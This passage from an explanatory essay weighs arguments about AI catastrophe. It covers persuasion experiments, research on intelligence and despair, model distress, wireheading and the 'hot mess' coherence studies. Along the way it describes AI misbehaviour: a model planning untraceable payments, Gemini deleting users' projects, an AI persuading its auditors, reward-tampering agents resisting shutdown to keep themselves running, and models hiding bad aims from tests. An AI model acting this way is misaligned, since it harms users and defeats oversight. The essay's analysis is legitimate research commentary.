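| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The experts had good reason to try hard, since the best in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the analysis that gives the AI a 4.1-point lead after coaching, its lead beforehand was 6.0 points, so the coaching narrowed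 the gap but didn't close it.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at spotting false claims.

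This result is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that speed is irrelevant in most areas and give persuasion as an example of an area where people are near the limit. But it also partly supports them, because the best human arguers matched the AI when both wrote at the same pace. The human debaters might have done better with prepared text, which is the kind of simple tool that the prediction allows, but the experimenters had disabled copying and pasting.

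Changing your opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice, so the first three experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. The fourth comes closer, because participants could give a charity any part of a £1 bonus. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, Save the Children, for seven years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. The size of the AI's lead is less certain than the fact that it raised more, because the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a lead of 10.8p in June, while the revised paper gives 14.7p.

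Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test of this kind, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Giving a few pence to a children's charity does not seriously go against a person's own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For persuasion this is premature, because nobody in these experiments did anything that could seriously harm themselves. But the results weaken the reason for the prediction, because trained people fell well short of the best possible performance in a text conversation.

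The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they hadn't registered in advance. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

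### Forecasting

The prediction about forecasting is easier to state precisely, because events eventually settle the questions. But a small advantage is hard to detect. Suppose the best possible forecast from all the available information gives each of many candidates in separate elections a 70% chance of winning, and a human forecaster says 65%. On the logarithmic scoring rule, the best forecast has an average penalty of 0.881 bits and the human's is 0.889. It would take roughly 1,400 independent elections to distinguish a difference this small from chance. Winning a tournament of, say, sixty questions would be almost no evidence of such an advantage.

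Whether such a difference is meaningful depends on how someone uses it, though Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it isn't. If the market price of a bet that pays £1 is 65p and the true chance is 70%, a buyer makes an average profit of 5p, or nearly 8%. A machine that could find thousands of such bets might make a lot of money from an advantage that hardly showed in its forecasting score. Its buying would raise the price, though, which would limit the profit.

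It is also hard to show that people are already near the limit, because, as with the coin flips, a plateau in their scores could be due to chance or to a pattern they have missed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they would need to decide how far to allow for known human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

### From beating experts to overpowering a society

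Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can beat experts at persuasion. Among participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. This could change an election if it happened on a large scale, and one AI model can hold many conversations at once. But the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to sit through a long discussion. Outside a study, many people wouldn't reply, and rival campaigns could use AI too.

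Overpowering a society by persuasion would be much harder. A machine would need people to keep doing things that were bad for them while others warned them to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned that persuasive AI will strengthen those who control it, such as governments, political campaigns and AI companies, but they mention that an AI with bad aims could try to influence the people who audit it. Convincing a few auditors may be easier than convincing a country, although auditors know they are dealing with a machine and have reason to be suspicious. None of the four experiments tested persuasion of this kind.

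In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their original essay, that their argument about jobs differs from their argument about misuse. New technology affects jobs slowly because organisations have to change how they work, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how resilient society is.

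They prefer spreading defences across society to having governments restrict which AI systems companies can release. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and they think hostile states could match the leading systems within months.

In another post that month, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

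Their point about attackers matters for the fear of AI itself as well as for misuse. A machine that acted against people's wishes would resemble an attacker more than a hospital's new software, so slow adoption would do little to restrain it. We would have to rely on limits to its access and on defenders with good tools of their own. If rivals can match the leading systems within months, those tools could be nearly as good as the machine's. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that make such calculations irrelevant, in which case a lead of a few months could decide who wins.

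## Trade-offs, despair and contemplation

A machine with the ability and access to overpower people might be too miserable or too contented to try. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski says that "for all we know" human-level intelligence could be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might succumb to despair or spend its time in contemplation. He is only half serious. He adds that such a mind might become obsessed with the risk of hyperintelligent machines and do nothing but blog about it, and later says that if AdSense, Google's advertising system, became sentient, it would upload itself into a self-driving car and drive off a cliff.

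Cegłowski claims only that this could happen, so he doesn't have to prove that it will. But the possibility is reassuring only if it is fairly likely, and we can look for evidence of that. If our intelligence is a compromise, biologists should be able to say what we would lose by having more. If despair comes with intelligence, it should be more common among the most intelligent people. Language models have produced text that resembles despair and contemplation, so we can also check whether more capable models produce more of it.

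### Evolution's compromises

In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made an evolutionary case for trade-offs in a paper about drugs that people take to improve their thinking. Evolution has had plenty of time to make any small change in brain chemistry that would improve our memory or attention, so they suspect that such changes have drawbacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?*, a press release about their paper, compares intelligence with height. Being eight feet tall would have some advantages, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Hills and Hertwig themselves draw a comparison with childbirth. A wider pelvis would make it safer to give birth to a baby with a large head, but would make walking upright less efficient.

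Hills and Hertwig describe two kinds of trade-off. One occurs within a single task, when too much of a trait is as bad as too little. Suppose someone picks berries from identical bushes that are five seconds' walk apart. The longer she stays at a bush, the fewer berries are left to find. In the formula they use as an illustration, she has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's berries after t seconds.

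| Seconds at each bush | Share of its berries picked | Share picked per second, including the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 6.7% |

She does best if she leaves after about three seconds. A drug that made her more persistent would help if she usually left too soon, but make her do worse if she already left at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite some evidence of this pattern. In one study, modafinil, a drug that increases alertness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were bad at a word-association task and hindered those who were good at it.

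These results are evidence of a limit on persistence rather than intelligence. Knowing when to leave a bush is a kind of intelligence, and someone who was better at judging this would pick more berries no matter how far apart the bushes were.

The other kind of trade-off is between different abilities. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. Hills and Hertwig argue that once evolution has reached the best compromise between two traits, any further gain in one must be outweighed by a loss in the other.

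Suppose a brain divides 100 units of energy between two abilities, and each ability's score is the square root of the energy it gets. An even split gives each a score of 7.07, or 14.14 in total. If ten units move from the second ability to the first, the scores become 7.75 and 6.32, and the total falls to 14.07. The trade-off is unavoidable only while the budget is fixed, since with 200 units both abilities could score 10.

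Hills and Hertwig conclude that a human mind enhanced in every domain, by drugs or similar means, is possible but extremely unlikely. They don't rule out a design better than the brain's.

### Which costs a machine would pay

The most obvious drawback of a large brain is the energy it needs. Ours uses about a fifth of the energy that our bodies consume at rest, and our ancestors had to find all of it as food. A machine needs energy too, but its owners can buy more electricity and chips. The trade-off remains in a sense, but the owners give up money. The limit that the birth canal places on brain size has no counterpart in machines.

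Of these trade-offs, the one over attention applies best to machines. Any agent with limited time has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another, and a machine can switch too early or too late. Its operators can reduce the problem, though, by running several copies that try different approaches at once, or by changing how persistent it is from one task to the next. A model that memorises its training examples too closely may do badly on new ones, much as Shereshevskii had trouble with faces. But a machine can keep a perfect record in a separate database and consult it only when necessary.

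Natural selection also favours intelligence only insofar as it leads to more surviving offspring, so a gain in intelligence that made people less fertile would tend to disappear. Some of the old disadvantages have since shrunk, because surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section and many people have more food than they need. Our intelligence may have been a good compromise for a primate that was often hungry, but we can't infer from this how intelligent a machine could become. Cegłowski's cheetah and motorcycle illustrate much the same point.

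None of these trade-offs involves despair. Hills and Hertwig's closest example is the anxiety people often feel after too much caffeine, which is a side effect of a drug. A machine could need a huge amount of electricity to be intelligent and still show no sign of misery, so Cegłowski's guess about despair needs separate evidence.

### Intelligence and mental health in people

The best-known evidence that despair goes with intelligence comes from Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. *High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,715 of its American members. It found that 26.8% reported a professional diagnosis of a mood disorder such as depression, compared with a national average of 9.5%. For anxiety disorders the figures were 20.0% and 10.9%. When members who only suspected they had a disorder were included, more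 than a third reported a mood disorder, and more than a third an anxiety disorder.

Karpinski and colleagues suggest that a "hyper brain" reacts more intensely to the world, and that this leads to rumination and worry. But they had no control group of people with average intelligence, and compared their respondents with national surveys instead. They emailed members who had agreed to take part in research, and 20–25% of them responded.

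Williams, Peyre and colleagues object in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (2022) that Mensa members are a poor sample of intelligent people. Children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem, and adults have to seek out a test and then choose to join.

Modest effects of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose highly intelligent people have mood disorders at the national rate of 9.5%. Suppose also those with a disorder are 1.5 times as likely as the others to take a test, 1.5 times as likely to join Mensa if they pass, and 1.5 times as likely to answer a survey about their health. Those with a disorder are then about 3.4 times as likely to end up in the results, and 26% of the respondents will have one. Nobody knows whether the real effects are that large, but a survey of members alone can't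 rule them out.

Williams and colleagues avoided the problem by using UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers took cognitive tests. They compared 16,137 people with very high scores with 236,273 whose scores were closer to the average. The high scorers were less likely to have general anxiety, with an odds ratio of 0.69. If 10% of the average group had it, about 7% of the high scorers would. They were also less likely to have post-traumatic stress disorder, and no mental disorder was significantly more common among them. They felt less socially isolated, which is some evidence against withdrawal as well as despair. The high scorers had more allergies but less asthma, so Karpinski and colleagues were partly right about physical health.

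UK Biobank also has a selection problem, because its volunteers are healthier than the general population, and it included too few people with rarer conditions, such as bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, to support firm conclusions about them. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) came closer to covering everyone. Norway used to test nearly all young men for military service, so the researchers had scores for 272,351 men, or 95.9% of those born there in the 1970s who were still alive to be tested. They then looked at the diagnoses these men received from family and emergency doctors between ages 36 and 40.

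About 30% of the men in the lowest of nine ability groups had some mental disorder, compared with 10% in the highest, and the rate fell steadily in between. The highest group was roughly the top 4%, similar to the people Mensa admits. When Nordmo and colleagues compared brothers and allowed for their education, the odds of a diagnosis were still about 10% lower for each step up the scale, so family background can't explain the whole pattern. But the figures leave out men who never saw a doctor about their symptoms, and the researchers can't rule out that abler men were less likely to go.

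Bipolar disorder is an exception. Nordmo and colleagues found only a weak link with ability. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of research on giftedness, describes long-term evidence that people of high ability are more likely to develop bipolar disorder but less likely to develop depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

On the whole, more intelligent people seem to have better mental health. This removes the most obvious support for Cegłowski's guess but doesn't refute it, because he was talking about minds significantly smarter than any person, and the top few per cent of human beings are limited evidence about such minds. The reasons for the pattern may not apply to machines either. For example, intelligent people tend to have suffered less trauma and to have better jobs.

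Even the Mensa survey doesn't describe people crippled by despair. Nearly three quarters of respondents reported no diagnosed mood disorder, and more than 40% of those who reported their highest salary had earned over $100,000 a year. Many people get a lot done while unhappy.

### Contemplation in language models

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on how it tested the model, describes behaviour that closely resembles Buddha-like contemplation. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other with few instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, blank space in place of silence, and emoji (one conversation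 contained 2,725 spirals). Many drew on Buddhist themes.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations drift towards from many starting points, and says that nobody trained the model to do it. In *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer of Anthropic's Bowman and Fish described it as a kind of feedback loop. Each copy responds to the other's last message, so a slight tendency can build up. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the last of 30 would be about 16 times as effusive as the first.

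The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a particular task or role, including harmful ones. In one test, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model started by planning a hidden network with untraceable payments and ended by writing short Zen-style verses. This is the closest recorded behaviour to that of Cegłowski's harmless sage.

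But the model did not turn to spiritual material in the other 87% of those tests. When Anthropic let the two free-running copies end their conversation at any point, they usually stopped after about seven turns, before any such material appeared. This suggests that the bliss had more to do with being unable to end the conversation than with an urge to meditate.

If contemplation were a drawback that comes with intelligence, we would expect more capable models to show more of it. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary of the welfare chapter in a later system card, Claude Mythos Preview showed less spiritual behaviour than Anthropic's earlier models, although it was more capable. The comparison is limited, since Anthropic may have changed its training in ways that discouraged such conversations.

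### Despair in language models

In 2025, users of Google's Gemini reported that it condemned itself when it failed at a task. Some of its outputs resembled exhaustion or pleas for help, and in a few cases it deleted a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. We don't know whether any feeling lies behind such text, but the argument about danger depends on whether the system keeps working, not on whether it feels anything.

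Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, measured the pattern in nine models. They gave each model questions, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. Another AI rated each reply for frustration, from 0 for none to 10 for an incoherent breakdown. When they rejected the answers to a puzzle over eight turns, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of conversations. Gemini models also showed elevated distress, though without the incoherence. Every non-Google model reached 5 less than 1% of the time.

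All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, and a Claude model did the rating, so the ratings might be biased against Google. To check, the researchers had an OpenAI model rate 260 of the replies again, and its scores were within one point of the originals 78% of the time. The examples they quote are also clearly not calm, including one that is mostly capital letters and crying faces.

Distress did not rise with ability in these tests. Gemma 3 27B showed distress, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are much more capable, stayed calm. OLMo, another fairly weak model, also stayed calm.

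The difference seems to come from training. Developers first produce a base model, which learns to continue text, and then train it further to act as an assistant. Soligo and colleagues had base and finished models continue the openings of frustrated replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike. The later training made Qwen and OLMo calmer but Gemma less calm. When the openings were still neutral in tone, the finished Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base model.

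To reduce the frustration, they first tried reassuring Gemma in the prompt. This helped somewhat, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. So they collected the calmest replies Gemma had given with reassurance, removed the reassurance, and paired each reply with a frustrated one to the same question. They then trained Gemma to make the calm reply in each pair more likely and the frustrated one less likely. After training on just 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, and Gemma's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not get worse.

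This is probably the best evidence against the idea that ability requires despair, at least in present models. If it did, removing the despair should have made Gemma less able. But we can't tell from the tests how much the despair had impaired Gemma's work, because giving up on a puzzle that has no solution is the right thing to do.

Such episodes are also rare in ordinary use, at least for the model Anthropic examined. The company screened 250,000 conversations between users and an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found signs of distress in 0.55% and of extreme happiness in 0.71%. Repeated requests for harmful content were the most common cause of distress.

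A despairing machine might not be safe either. Cegłowski imagines that despair would cripple it, but Gemini destroyed people's work in apparent despair. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a guide to spotting distressed behaviour in models, which covers insults and anger at the user as well as self-loathing and giving up. Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might pursue goals of its own to reduce its distress.

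### What developers would select

People who expect catastrophe can answer both of Cegłowski's guesses in the same way. AI companies train and test many versions of their systems, and they have good reason to retrain or discard one that gives up on its work or turns to poetry instead, since few customers would pay for it.

His guesses are therefore reassuring only if they hold for nearly every highly intelligent machine. Suppose despair would cripple 90% of the designs developers might try, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one works is 65% after ten attempts and 99.5% after fifty.

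The attempts would not be independent if intelligence itself led to despair. If any sufficiently clever mind would see that nothing is worth doing, it wouldn't matter how many designs the developers tried. But Häggström's point about goals applies here too. A machine that wants only paperclips would judge what is worth doing by the number of paperclips, so making more would never seem pointless to it.

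Developers can select only against faults they can see. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 after the first turn to 5.5 by the eighth, so someone who checked only its first replies would have found little wrong. Training can also hide a fault without removing it. Soligo and colleagues found that their training had also reduced signs of negative emotion inside Gemma, but they caution that this may not be enough in more capable models.

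A model's own account of its state doesn't settle the matter. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have learned in training to give approved answers to questions about its welfare, so we can't infer much from its apparent calm.

Cegłowski could take some comfort from this. A machine might pass every test and stop functioning only once it became far more intelligent than anything its developers had examined. But a machine that had learned to conceal bad aims would pass the same tests and keep working.

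## Whether a very capable machine would stay on its task

A machine that did not despair could still accomplish little, because it might be too lazy to try or too inconsistent to make progress.

### The roommate and the butter robot

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a former roommate who lay around all day smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. He thinks people who fear AI have no good reason to assume that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. He suggests that an AI might use its superhuman powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

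Bostrom predicted a very strong interest in self-improvement only in one special case, not in every intelligent agent, so one idle genius is not enough to refute him. The roommate is also an odd example for Cegłowski to choose, because a brilliant man who wants little besides video games is a good illustration of the orthogonality thesis, which Cegłowski rejects.

MIRI agrees that people don't maximise anything, and takes this as a sign that we might be able to design machines with limited ambitions. It doubts that we will get them by default, since nobody profits from a system that plays World of Warcraft perfectly and does nothing else. It also says that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness, because economics, game theory and AI all use a mathematics of agents that maximise some quantity. A developer who wants a lazy machine has to work out how to describe one.

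Even a small goal can justify unlimited effort. Suppose a machine's only goal is to have one brownie by noon, and the order it has placed has a 99% chance of arriving in time. A second order from another shop raises the chance of success to 99.99%. Guarding the door raises it a little further, and so does stopping anyone who might switch the machine off. A machine that maximises its chance of success always has a reason to do more. We could tell it to stop once it reaches 99%, but then it has no reason to prefer a harmless plan that reaches 99% to a harmful one.

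MIRI wrote its reply in 2017, and today's language models only partly fit this picture. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model doesn't start out as an optimiser, and that developers have to train it to act like one. Laziness may therefore be easier to obtain than MIRI expected, but MIRI's point about profit still applies.

Cegłowski also argues that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He expects a paperclip maximiser to spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing with strangers on a paperclip forum. He mentions a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that asks its maker what its purpose is. When it learns that it exists to pass the butter, it stares at its hands in despair.

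If complex motives are part of the meaning of "intelligent", a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips isn't intelligent, but it could plan just as well and be just as dangerous. Cegłowski's claim is stronger as a prediction that very capable machines will have complex motives, because evidence from animals supports it. Vamplew and colleagues note that evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet has produced animals with many separate drives. Even an animal's appetite for salt depends on several signals, from its tongue, its gut and the concentration of its blood. Vamplew and colleagues argue that sophisticated social behaviour and language are far more likely to come from an agent that weighs several objectives than from one that maximises a single reward.

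But they also urge developers to give AI systems several objectives, because they think a powerful system with a single reward would be unacceptably risky. Developers wouldn't need this advice if complex motives came automatically with intelligence.

MIRI replies that a complex mind can have a simple goal. A corporation that tries only to maximise its net present value may still have thousands of employees and elaborate plans. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will build a factory instead of writing poetry. MIRI adds that complex or changeable goals needn't be humane. People probably have more complicated motives than any other animal, and we have driven many other species to extinction.

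### Wireheading

An agent that pursues reward can also avoid its task by "wireheading", which means getting reward by tampering with the reward signal or with the goal itself. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. AIXI can stay idle under a dogmatic prior, but only because its model of the world is wrong, whereas a wireheading machine might have a perfect model of its situation.

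The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach summed up the idea in a quip he called the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, though it has no proof. According to Bach, a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its own reward function.

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, gives a worked example. A machine has to put eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid by sliding them one at a time. Its utility function is

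- 100 − n if the tiles are in order
- −n if they are not

where n is the number of steps so far. From Menezes's starting position the puzzle takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. Now suppose the machine can also rewrite its utility function. It could choose a new one that gives every arrangement of the tiles a score of infinity. Nothing beats infinity, so Menezes concludes that the machine will rewrite the function, leave the tiles alone and become inert.

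Menezes thinks that protecting the utility function would only delay this, because a superintelligence can by definition get round any barrier a human designer could think of. But the definition he uses, which is Bostrom's, doesn't imply that. A mind can greatly exceed ours in virtually all domains and still face barriers it can't get round. For example, MIRI mentions that all the computing power in the universe would not be enough to crack a standard kind of encryption key by trying every possibility. Still, a machine that couldn't crack the key might persuade someone to hand it over, and Menezes does mention manipulation as one route.

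A more basic problem with the example is that Menezes scores the two options with different functions. Under the original function, solving the puzzle scores 98. Rewriting the function scores −1 if it counts as one step, because it leaves the tiles out of order. Rewriting scores infinity only under the new function, which the machine doesn't have when it chooses. Häggström's paperclip machine likewise evaluated a change of goal by its present goal. A parent would probably refuse a drug that made her certain her children were safe whether or not they were, because she wants them to be safe and the drug wouldn't help with that.

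This reply works for a machine whose goal is to have the tiles in order, but not for one whose goal is to have its utility function return a high number, whatever the number measures. A developer could find it hard to tell which kind training had produced, because both do the task equally well as long as tampering is impossible. Doing the task is then the only way to get a high number.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined several kinds of agent, much like AIXI, with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. An agent whose goal is to observe some particular result would use it too. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, since it would learn nothing from observations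 it had made up.

A deluded agent might still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose program is part of its environment, so that the environment can alter or destroy the program. They concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward-maximising agent in this situation behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

Suppose a machine has taken control of its reward and gives itself the maximum every day until someone switches it off. If the chance of being switched off is 10% a year, it can expect to last about ten years. If it can reduce that chance to 0.1%, it can expect to last about a thousand years and collect a hundred times as much reward. It can't raise its daily reward any further, so it can only gain more by protecting itself, and people are an obvious threat.

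Menezes avoids this conclusion by making the new score infinite and the same for every outcome, so that protection adds nothing. But a machine that gives every outcome the same score has no reason to prefer inactivity either. What it does would depend on details of its program that Menezes doesn't describe.

Menezes doesn't conclude that superintelligence would be safe. He accepts that the usual dangers apply to any machine that is cleverer than people but not yet clever enough to defeat the best protection of its utility function. Stronger protection therefore makes designed machines more dangerous, because they stay on their task for longer. He also fears that a machine might start an evolutionary process before it tampers with its utility function, and that an evolved superintelligence would value its own persistence above everything else.

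If a machine became inert, its developers would probably restore an earlier copy, strengthen the protection and try again, which would put the machine back in the range that Menezes considers dangerous.

### The hot mess hypothesis

A machine that never stops working might still achieve nothing if its actions undermine one another. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the argument for catastrophe relies on the assumption that a superintelligent machine would be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He wrote that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and constantly sabotage themselves. He proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

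Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by recruiting 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entries in all, made up of animals and other organisms, famous people, human institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed goal accounts for an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis. Among living creatures, among institutions and among AI models, the entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

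Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and gives several reasons for caution. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently from each other. We may also rate clever animals as incoherent because we can't follow their plans. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. If that is the explanation, a superintelligence would seem incoherent to us however well it pursued its goal.

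His most important caveat is that an agent can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He suggests that effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while an agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

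Critics built on this point. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter said the argument assumes that an agent can harm only less coherent agents. The survey results suggest that this premise is false, since the cleverer animals ranked as less coherent but the simpler ones have little power over them. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

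### The 2026 test

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Hägele and colleagues to look for the same pattern in the errors of AI models. They divided each model's error into two parts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model answers it many times. If it always says 12, its squared error is 4, and all of this is bias, a consistent mistake. If it says 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its squared error is also 4, but its average answer is exactly right. All of its error is now variance, or inconsistency between attempts. A model that alternates between 11 and 13 has some of each. Its average is off by 2, which gives a squared bias of 4, and its answers vary around that average by 1, which gives a variance of 1. Its average squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the sum of the two. This always works:

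error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". The table gives invented figures for two models.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |
| Stronger, averaging six attempts | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 33% |

The stronger model has less than half the total error of the weaker one, but its error-incoherence is three times as high, mostly because its consistent mistakes have nearly disappeared. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a model becoming less reliable.

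For the real measurements, Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in several settings:

- Multiple-choice questions, from a difficult science test called GPQA and a general knowledge test called MMLU.
- SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real faults in software and automatic tests check the result.
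- Questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

They also trained small models of their own to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley by walking downhill.

In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models think for longer about harder questions. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

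The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Mistakes in the answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assumed were correct, may help explain the trend on easy questions. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer is marked wrong every time, and the formula counts this as bias.

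The imitation task gave a clearer result. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned where the lowest point was before they learned to reach it reliably.

Inconsistency can be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same, as in the last row of the table. They warn that this is often impractical for a machine acting in the world, because it can't undo one attempt and try again. But a machine could compare many drafts of a plan before taking the first step.

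### What the measure leaves out

RobertM criticised the study in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". By this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and a superhuman machine that almost never errs could be extremely incoherent. He also considers the results on model size mixed at best. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the larger ones made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions.

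The gap between the measure and the ordinary meaning of incoherence is easiest to see when a task has only two outcomes. If a model succeeds with probability q and we score success as 1 and failure as 0, its average squared error is 1 − q. The squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), so variance's share of the error is q. A model that does something harmful in 1% of its attempts is therefore 99% incoherent by this measure, even if it carries out the same careful theft every time it fails. The measure reflects how predictable a failure is from one attempt to the next, but not whether the model was pursuing a goal when it failed.

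This doesn't explain away the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions they thought about for longer, and on a task with two outcomes, lower accuracy would make them less incoherent.

But the finding may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied answers whichever model made them. Dividing the attempts at each question into halves doesn't rule this out.

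*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence mixes failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the relevant information and still make a bad choice. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the model had forgotten the instruction. Its author expects forgetting to explain most of the incoherence, but hasn't run the experiment.

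Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. In replies to RobertM, they said they had studied only whether errors are consistent between attempts, and that other kinds of coherence also matter for safety. They changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and admitted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. In their revised blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and say the effect of longer reasoning is their most robust finding.

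They rejected the claim that the results have no bearing on superintelligence. One of them argued that trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of measuring, but a trend that depends on the task is hard to extrapolate. The experiments were also run in the summer of 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable models.

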